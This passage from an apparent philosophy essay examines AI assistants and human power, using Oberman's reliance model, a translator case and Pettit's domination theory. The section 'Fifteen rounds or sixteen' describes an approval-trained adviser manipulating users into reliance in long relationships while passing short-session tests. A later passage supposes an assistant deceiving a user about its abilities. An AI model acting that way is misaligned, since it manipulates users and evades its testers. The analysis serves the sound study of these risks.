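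Oberman represents her reliance by a number, ε, between 0 and 1. With probability ε she does what the latest message recommends, and otherwise she does what she would have done anyway. Each message then changes her reliance:

new ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly the message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. A plain answer has an η of 0, and a flattering message has a higher η. If every message has an η of 0.1 and reliance does not fade, her reliance ε goes from 0 to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271. The steps get smaller because she has less independence left to lose. If δ is 0.05 instead, her reliance levels off at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.05), or two thirds.

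Oberman measures the person's power as the best result she can guarantee, by her own standards, whatever the adviser says. To calculate it, he finds the worst result the adviser's messages could cause under each of her possible plans, then takes the best of those results. He measures the adviser's power as the furthest it could move events from the course they would have taken without the adviser.

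In his simplest example, the person chooses each day between a hard task she values at 1 and an easy one she values at 0. On her own, she always chooses the hard one. If ε is 0.3 and an adviser always recommends the easy task, she chooses it on 30% of days. She can therefore guarantee an average of only 0.7 a day, and the adviser's power is 0.3.

He rejected a single measure for both because we want to know different things about them. If he had measured both by the best results available, an adviser nobody listened to could score well just because the person being advised was good at looking after herself. If he had measured both by how much events change, he would have missed a flattering message that has no immediate effect but makes her more likely to obey later. Being able to wreck someone's plans should also count as power when we assess a threat, but it isn't what people mean when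 they want more power over their own lives.

He also rejected empowerment, because a loss measured in bits does not show what people can still achieve by their own standards. POWER, another measure from AI research, averages the best results an agent can get across many possible goals. Oberman objects, in a mathematical version of Barry's distinction between power and luck, that an agent would score highly if it received large rewards whatever it did.

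Oberman's measure registers power that nobody uses. Suppose the adviser always recommends the hard task, which the person would choose anyway. The person does the hard task every day and loses nothing, but if ε is 0.4 she can guarantee only 0.6, because she could not fully resist if the advice changed. Oberman connects this with Pettit's view of freedom as not being subject to another's will.

He also defines an overall index of disempowerment, which shows no loss in this case. The index includes a credit for the adviser being kinder than it might have been, and here that credit is 0.4, which exactly cancels the 0.4 she can no longer guarantee. The overall index is the one to use for judging how well she is doing, but whether she is in the adviser's power should be judged by the guarantee.

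Guaranteed power is therefore the person's ability to get results *despite* the adviser, which combines an ability with the relation recorded in Abizadeh's fourth place. The adviser's power to affect events is measured by a separate number.

### Fifteen rounds or sixteen

An adviser would have a reason to build reliance if its developers rewarded it for users' approval. Oberman assumes that people approve more of an adviser they already rely on, so a message that builds reliance may lose some approval now but gain more later. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave potentially disempowering conversations more thumbs up than average, which partly supports this assumption, although they did not measure reliance.

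In Oberman's example, a message that builds reliance loses the adviser 0.1 of approval immediately but raises ε from 0 to 0.01, which adds 0.01 of approval in every later round. The adviser values each round 5% less than the one before. In a session of fifteen rounds, the extra approval from the fourteen later rounds is worth 0.097 in total. This is less than the 0.1 lost, so the adviser's best policy is just to answer the questions. In a session of sixteen rounds, the total is 0.102, so the adviser gains by sending one such message.

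At sixteen rounds, the adviser's behaviour changes but the harm is still tiny. A second such message would lose the adviser more than it gained, so the person's reliance reaches only 1%. In a relationship with no fixed end, however, Oberman's formulas imply that the same adviser would build reliance (ε) for 64 rounds, until it reached about 47%. The switch between fifteen and sixteen rounds depends on the numbers he chose, so it can't be used to decide how long a real conversation should be. But the example shows that an adviser trained in the same way may be harmless in short sessions and manipulative in a long relationship. Testers who try an assistant only in short sessions could therefore miss the problem.

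Oberman considers two safeguards that do not depend on a single check before release. One is a cap on reliance, which limits how much of her guarantee a person can lose from any point onwards but can't undo harm that has already happened. Suppose the cap holds ε, the chance that she follows the advice in each round, at 5%, and the adviser keeps recommending that she sign a contract she could never get out of. The chance that she has signed after 60 rounds is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%.

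The other safeguard is to end the relationship regularly and start again with no reliance. If the sessions are short enough, the adviser never gains by building reliance. Oberman describes this as wiping memory, but a company can wipe only the assistant's memory, not the user's habit of trusting it. He allows for users who come back already trusting the adviser, and a reset is much less effective for them.

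The model misses some losses. It treats what the person could do alone as fixed, so it would not show that the driver had forgotten how to find her way. It also doesn't cover changes in what people want, which Oberman leaves for future work. Someone who checks every piece of advice has an ε of 0 and a full guarantee, even if years of conversation have taught her to want whatever the adviser recommends. The model can also exaggerate a loss, because it leaves out people who use advice to make better plans of their own. For example, a driver might guess from an odd turning that there is traffic ahead and pick another route.

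## One case judged by both accounts

An invented case with simple numbers makes the two accounts easier to compare. Ana (not the committee member) translates instruction manuals, one at a time. She writes eight languages well enough to sell her work, so she can bring about any of 8 outcomes, such as a manual in Dutch or one in Galician. That is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. She then subscribes to an AI assistant that lets her deliver manuals in 64 languages, or log₂ 64 = 6 bits. The company that provides the assistant can block any language for any customer, but has never done so.

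In one continuation of the story, the *veto case*, Ana keeps up all eight of her own languages. Her guaranteed power, meaning what she can secure whatever the provider does, therefore stays at 3 bits, but the provider can veto the other 56 languages.

In the *forgotten-languages case*, Ana uses the assistant for everything. After three years she can no longer write four of her languages well enough to sell. She can still deliver all 64 languages with the assistant but only 4 without it, so her guaranteed power has fallen to 2 bits and the provider's veto covers 60 of them.

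In the *idle-vote case*, Ana keeps her eight languages, but her town's vote changes. Residents used to vote on which of four plans for the town centre the council would carry out, so together they had log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power over the result. Now the council, its bank and the local builders rely on separate AI systems that keep adjusting to one another's forecasts. Residents still vote, but the vote no longer affects which plan emerges, and nobody else can choose the plan either.

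| | Before the assistant | Veto | Forgotten languages | Idle vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Languages Ana can deliver | 8 (3 bits) | 64 (6 bits) | 64 (6 bits) | 64 (6 bits) |
| Languages she can deliver whatever the provider does | 8 (3 bits) | 8 (3 bits) | 4 (2 bits) | 8 (3 bits) |
| Languages the provider can block | 0 | 56 | 60 | 56 |
| Plans the town can choose between | 4 (2 bits) | 4 (2 bits) | 4 (2 bits) | No choice (0 bits) |

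### Counting only what Ana can do

Someone who counts only Ana's present abilities will conclude from the top row of the table that her power has doubled from 3 bits to 6 in every case. The provider's veto doesn't lower the count, because the provider isn't using it. The four forgotten languages don't lower it either, because the assistant makes up for them.

The idle vote makes almost no difference either, because Ana could never choose the plan by herself. Suppose only two of the plans could win, and each of 1,000 other voters was 55% likely to back the favourite. Ana's vote would then break a tie in about one of every 6,000 such elections. She has lost almost nothing as an individual, although the town as a whole has lost all its say in the choice.

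Weighting outcomes by importance would not help. A manual in Mandarin is probably worth more to Ana than one in Faroese, but Oberman points out that some comparisons need no weights. If a person can achieve everything in one position that she could in another, she has at least as much power in the first on any sensible measure. With the assistant, Ana can do everything she could do before and more. The same reasoning shows that her guaranteed power has fallen in the forgotten-languages case, whatever the languages are worth, because the four she still has are among the eight she started with. An analyst would notice this only by asking what she could do without the provider.

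### Counting everyone's abilities

A fuller ability account covers every row of the table because it also lists what the provider can do, what Ana can guarantee and what the town can do collectively. The provider's veto is an ability like any other, as the classificatory reduction implies.

The list is useful only if it records who has each ability. The provider can block or allow each of 56 languages separately, so it can choose among 2⁵⁶ different menus for Ana, which is 56 bits. If we added this to Ana's 6 bits, the total would be 62, compared with 3 before she subscribed, and the veto would look like an enormous gain in power. When Ana forgot four of her languages, the total would rise again, to 66.

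Collective abilities need their own entries, because the town could choose the plan for its centre even though none of Ana's neighbours could. A group can have such a power before it acts. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, gives the example of holidaymakers who, even before they link arms, have the power to rescue a swimmer by forming a human chain.

Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, distinguish several ways in which people can do together what they can't do alone. Shoppers move prices without intending to, while a corporation has procedures for forming common judgements and acting on them. Voters fall in between, since they want different results but share the aim of settling the matter by democratic rules. The town's 2 bits belonged to the residents as a group of this kind. In the idle-vote case, the residents lose those bits and nobody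 else gains them.

### Looking for relations

A relational theorist would notice the veto without first counting languages. On Wartenberg's definition, the provider has power over Ana because it controls which courses of action are open to her.

Other relational definitions give less straightforward answers. Carter (2007), in *Social Power and Negative Freedom*, uses a classification by the political scientist Mario Stoppino, in which power over people works through their will. If the Australian government fenced off the whole outback, a resident of Milan could not enter it. Carter calls this preclusion rather than power, because the fence leaves the resident nothing to decide. In the same way, a provider that simply blocked Finnish would not be exercising power over Ana. The provider would be exercising power over her if it got her to stop criticising it by threatening to block Finnish.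 Since it could make that threat at any time, it already has the potential for power over her in Stoppino's sense.

Kolodny's account of subordination fits this case less well. According to Pettit, Kolodny thinks that only individual people can be superior or inferior to one another, and that ranking a person below a collective body is "a kind of category mistake". On that view, a company cannot subordinate Ana, whatever it can do to her. Pettit holds that companies, councils and states can all dominate people. Pettit's account is more useful for judging AI providers, because most customers will never deal with any particular person who decides what happens to their accounts.

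In the forgotten-languages case, the relation between Ana and the provider has the same form as before, and the provider has done nothing new. Ana is more dependent on the provider, and a relational theorist can say so. But to say how much more, the theorist has to work out what she could still do without the assistant, which is a question about her abilities.

The idle vote is harder for the relational account, because there is no holder of power. A theorist who agrees with Hayward that social structures can be sources of power could say that the arrangement of AI systems has power over the town. Lovett and Pettit allow only that structures dominate people "in a derived sense" when the structures give some people the ability to dominate others. The structure in this town gives nobody that ability.

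A relational theorist could reply that the residents used to have power over the council and have now lost it. This is true, but it doesn't explain what is wrong, because losing power over someone can be an improvement, as when a husband loses his legal power over his wife. The residents have a complaint because they used their power over the council to choose what their town would look like, and the ability to make that choice is a power-to.

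### Whether an unused veto is a loss

Both accounts can represent the provider's veto. They differ on whether Ana loses anything by it while it goes unused. In the veto case, after all, she has gained 56 languages and kept the eight she had.

Pettit thinks an agent dominates someone in a choice if it can interfere in that choice more or less at will. It can interfere by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, misrepresenting it or credibly threatening to do any of these. In one of his examples, an employer could fire a worker for speaking for or against the government, but lets the worker speak at election time. The worker speaks only with the employer's permission, just as Ana translates into Finnish only with the provider's permission.

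Kramer and Carter reply that a theory of freedom can explain what is bad about such cases without treating domination as a separate loss. *Freedom and the Rule of Law* (Kramer 2010) holds that a person is free to do something if and only if she is able to do it. This makes freedom an ability and seems to imply that threats do not reduce it. Carter accepts that if his neighbour opened a door in the garden wall and threatened to kill him for walking through it, he would still be free to walk through.

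On their view, the threat removes combinations of options. Suppose the provider would block all 56 languages if Ana criticised it in public. She can still criticise it, and she can still deliver a manual in any of 64 languages, so we find no loss if we count options one at a time. But she cannot both criticise the provider and deliver in one of those 56 languages. Without the threat, she could speak out or keep quiet, and then deliver in any language, which makes 2 × 64 = 128 combinations. With it, she has 64 combinations in which she keeps quiet and 8 in which she speaks out, or 72 in all.

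Ana suffers this loss even if she never criticises the provider. Kramer holds that other people's dispositions can make someone unfree, so she is less free if the provider *would* block the languages. But if the provider would do nothing, she has all 128 combinations. When nobody knows what it would do, her loss depends on how likely it is to interfere. *Freedom and Actual Interference* quotes Carter's explanation that dominated people are less free "because the probability of their suffering constraints is always greater" than it would otherwise be. If the provider has a 1% chance of punishing criticism, Ana's expected loss is 1% of 56 combinations, or about half of one.

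For slaves and their masters, both theories usually give the same verdict, because masters are likely to interfere. Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, points out that the theories may agree either because domination and the loss of options are the same thing or because they are different things that usually occur together. The veto case suggests that they are different. The provider earns money from every language and would lose customers by blocking one, so suppose the chance that it blocks the 56 languages in a given year is 1 in 1,000. Ana can then expect to have 8 + 56 × 0.999 = 63.94 languages. The veto reduces her expected number of languages by only about a twentieth of a language, while Pettit would say that she is in the provider's power however small the chance is.

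A simple expected count like this can show a gain even when a veto is very likely. If the provider were 99% likely to block the extra languages, Ana would still have 8.56 on average, more than the 8 she started with. In the forgotten-languages case, she has 4 languages for certain and 60 that depend on the provider, so her expected count would still be above 8 unless the chance of a block exceeded 93%. Kramer's own measure is more complicated, and he isn't committed to these figures. But few people would think that a translator who was 90% likely to lose 60 of her 64 languages had gained from the arrangement.

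The probability that the provider will block a language can also change. Unlike the probability of a flood, it depends on the company's intentions, which might change after a takeover or a quarrel with a government. Ana would need to know those intentions to estimate the risk, and she would have to revise her estimate whenever they changed, but she can find out that the company has a veto by reading her contract. This is a practical reason to record the veto separately, and Carter and Kramer could accept it without agreeing that the veto makes her less free.

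Whether it is a loss depends on what we compare her with. Compared with her own past, Ana has lost nothing in the veto case, since the provider can at worst leave her with the eight languages she had before. Another translator, Bea, runs her own copy of the same software on her own computer, so nobody can block any of her 64 languages. Ana has the same abilities as Bea but 3 bits less guaranteed power. It is more accurate to say that Ana's gain is insecure than that she has lost something.

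This can change even if the veto stays the same. If Ana rents a larger office and drops her old Galician clients because she expects to have 64 languages, a block would leave her worse off than if she had never subscribed. She could still write Galician, but she would have no clients for it and would still have to pay the rent on the larger office.

Pettit is mainly concerned with *basic liberties*, the choices that people need in order to flourish in their society, such as speaking, moving house, managing their own affairs and making contracts. He does not regard every dominated choice as a serious grievance, and he asks for adequate rather than total protection. By his "eyeball test", people have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to each other because of the other's power to interfere.

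Guaranteed power affects whether Ana passes it. If she can earn a living from her own eight languages, she can complain about the provider's prices without worrying much about the reply. With only four, she might keep quiet. Even if the provider had the same contract and the same good intentions in both cases, in the second it would have power over her livelihood as well as her choice of language.

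### Whether anyone escapes domination

If unused power over someone makes them unfree, it is hard to see who would be free. Simpson imagines a slave with three masters. None of them could interfere with him alone, but any two could together. All three are benevolent and have no plans to cooperate. Simpson argues that they still dominate the slave, because only their goodwill protects him and Pettit does not accept goodwill as protection. But everyone is in a similar position. A few neighbours acting together could overpower almost anyone, and so could the people whose job is to stop them.

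Simpson concludes that freedom from domination is impossible in any society. He finds the same problem in Pettit's account of politics, where citizens keep the state from dominating them by being able to resist it together. He argues that citizens with that much collective power could also use it against any individual.

Suppose three rival AI companies each offer an assistant that covers Ana's 56 extra languages. None of them could block her alone, because she would switch to another, but together they could. On Simpson's reasoning, Pettit would have to say that the three companies dominate her just as a single provider would, and that competition has therefore not made her any freer.

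Lovett and Pettit answer that a group has power over someone only if it is in a position to use it. Its members need to know that the others are willing to act, and to know of some plan for acting together. If two strangers would each like to attack the same jogger but neither knows about the other, they don't dominate her. By contrast, white customers in a café in the American South in the early twentieth century could dominate a black visitor without saying a word, because each knew that the others would help throw the visitor out.

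The same test settles the case of the three firms. If they compete and know little about one another's decisions, they have no joint veto over Ana, although they might acquire one. If all three automatically apply a shared blocklist, they already have a joint veto. Pettit describes this as the difference between what is possible *for* an existing agent and the possibility *that* such an agent comes to exist.

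Pettit is right that most possible gangs have no power over anyone. But he and Lovett accept that a slave may have good reason to fear masters who could easily come to an agreement. Because those masters don't yet have power as a team, Lovett and Pettit explain the fear by the probability that they will form one. So for groups that do not yet exist, Pettit agrees with his critics, Carter and Kramer, that probability is what matters. They still disagree about holders of power like Ana's provider, which can act without waiting for anyone else.

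Simpson's objection also shows a problem with giving goodwill no weight. He describes a Dalit, a member of the group at the bottom of India's caste system, who draws water from a village well where upper-caste people would once have lynched him for it. The villagers now all reject caste, and he no longer thinks about the danger. Simpson argues that if only external checks count, the villagers' rejection of caste has not made him any freer. On Lovett and Pettit's view, whether he is freer depends on whether the villagers could still readily organise an attack if they wanted to. But he is surely better off either way, so an analyst should record how likely people are to use a power as well as whether they have it.

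### Doctors and teachers

The relational account could also raise false alarms, since many useful relationships give one person power over another. Suppose a pharmacy stocks 64 medicines that might help Ana. She can buy 8 herself and needs her doctor's signature for the other 56. The numbers and the form of the relation are the same as in the veto case. On Wartenberg's definition, the doctor has power over Ana, just as the provider does.

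This is a mistake only if saying that someone has "power over" another is a criticism. Wartenberg did not think it was, since he thought people could use power over others to benefit them. But a relational theorist who wants to criticise the provider and not the doctor has to point to another difference between them.

The doctor's power over Ana is limited in several ways. The doctor may refuse only on medical grounds, Ana can ask for a second opinion, and a medical board can review what the doctor did. Pettit makes a similar point about lifesavers whom a council hires to watch a beach. They would dominate the swimmers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim, which suggests that the limits on their authority matter more than their good intentions. Kolodny, as Pettit reports him, says unequal power is less objectionable when it is brief, applies only in certain contexts,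 is easy to escape, operates under egalitarian rules or belongs to a relationship that is otherwise equal.

The provider does badly by these standards if its contract lets it block languages for any reason and no rival covers them. It would do better if it had to give notice, state its grounds and accept an independent appeal, though it could still block just as many languages.

Ana's approval does not seem enough to make the doctor's power harmless. *Non-domination and pure negative liberty* (2012) argues that Pettit's reply to Carter and Kramer leaves him with a dilemma. One option is to concede that domination does not limit a person's freedom when she regards it as consistent with her own best interests. This would be hard to accept, because a customer whom the provider has misled about its intentions may also think that the provider's veto is good for her.

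Pettit distinguishes these cases better by asking who controls the interference. In Simpson's example, someone who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to the alcohol cabinet and makes the friend promise to return it only 24 hours after being asked. The friend restricts the drinker's choices but does not dominate the drinker, because the drinker set the terms. If the friend instead withheld the key out of concern for the drinker's health, Pettit would call it domination. Ana could similarly ask the provider to lock her out of the assistant every evening so that she stops working. The provider would then block all 56 languages for part of every day, but this would not add to its power over her as long as it had to follow her instructions.

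By this standard the doctor's power is still partly domination, since Ana did not write the rules on prescriptions. That makes some sense, because patients have good reason to want second opinions and medical boards even when they like their doctors.

Teaching raises a different problem, because a teacher who shows a student a gap in a proof changes what the student writes next. Carter notes that rational persuasion is a form of power on Stoppino's definition, but that nobody with a negative conception of freedom thinks it makes people unfree. If relational theorists treated every influence as a warning sign, they would object to every good lesson. They can avoid this by looking only for control over people's options, as Wartenberg did. The teacher's grades would still count as power over the student, but the teacher's arguments would not.

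However, this narrower test might miss a loss caused by deception in the forgotten-languages case. Suppose the assistant talked Ana out of practising Galician by telling her, falsely, that its own Galician was better than hers. She would have lost the language although the assistant neither took it away nor threatened her. Pettit's definition of interference covers this, because it includes misrepresenting someone's options. An assistant that told her truthfully that few clients want Galician would not have interfered, even if she stopped practising as a result. To tell the two cases apart, an analyst would need to know what the assistant told her and whether it was true.

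### What an analyst needs to record

Gilabert suggests fifteen questions about any power, including who holds it, over whom and with what resources, and how the circumstances arose and might change. For each power in Ana's case, an analyst must at least record whose ability it is, which outcomes it covers, whom it depends on and who could revoke it.

| Whose ability | Over which outcomes | Dependent on whom | Revocable by whom |
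|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's | Manuals in the languages she keeps up herself | Clients who buy them | No single party |
| Ana's | Manuals in the other languages | The provider | The provider, for any reason its contract allows |
| The provider's | Blocking those languages | Its engineers, and the lack of a rival that covers them | A legislature or court, and in effect a new competitor |
| The town's, before the vote became idle | Which of four plans the council adopts | The council, its bank and the builders | Those three together, even if none of them meant to |

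The analyst would have to collect different evidence for each entry. Ana could find out which languages she has kept up by translating a page in each without the assistant. The analyst should check the provider's software as well as its contract, since the software might allow more than the contract does. The analyst could also ask Ana to move her work to a competitor for a week to see whether switching would free her.

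The town's power is harder to check, because the residents can see that they are still voting. They could compare the plan that wins the vote with the plan the process produces. If the process ignored the vote and was equally likely to produce any of the four plans, it would match the vote a quarter of the time, and three times in a row only once in 64. But if the AI systems ignored the vote and still usually chose the plan that most residents happened to prefer, the plans would keep matching. The residents would then be lucky in Barry's sense, and might not discover that they had lost their power until they wanted a different plan from the one the AI systems chose.

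No single resident could reconnect the vote to the result, but the town as a whole could perhaps force the council to go back to carrying out the winning plan. Lovett and Pettit's conditions for collective power apply here too. The residents would have to know that the vote no longer affected the result, know that their neighbours also objected, and have some plan for acting together. An analyst who wrote "revocable by the residents" in the table would need evidence of all three.
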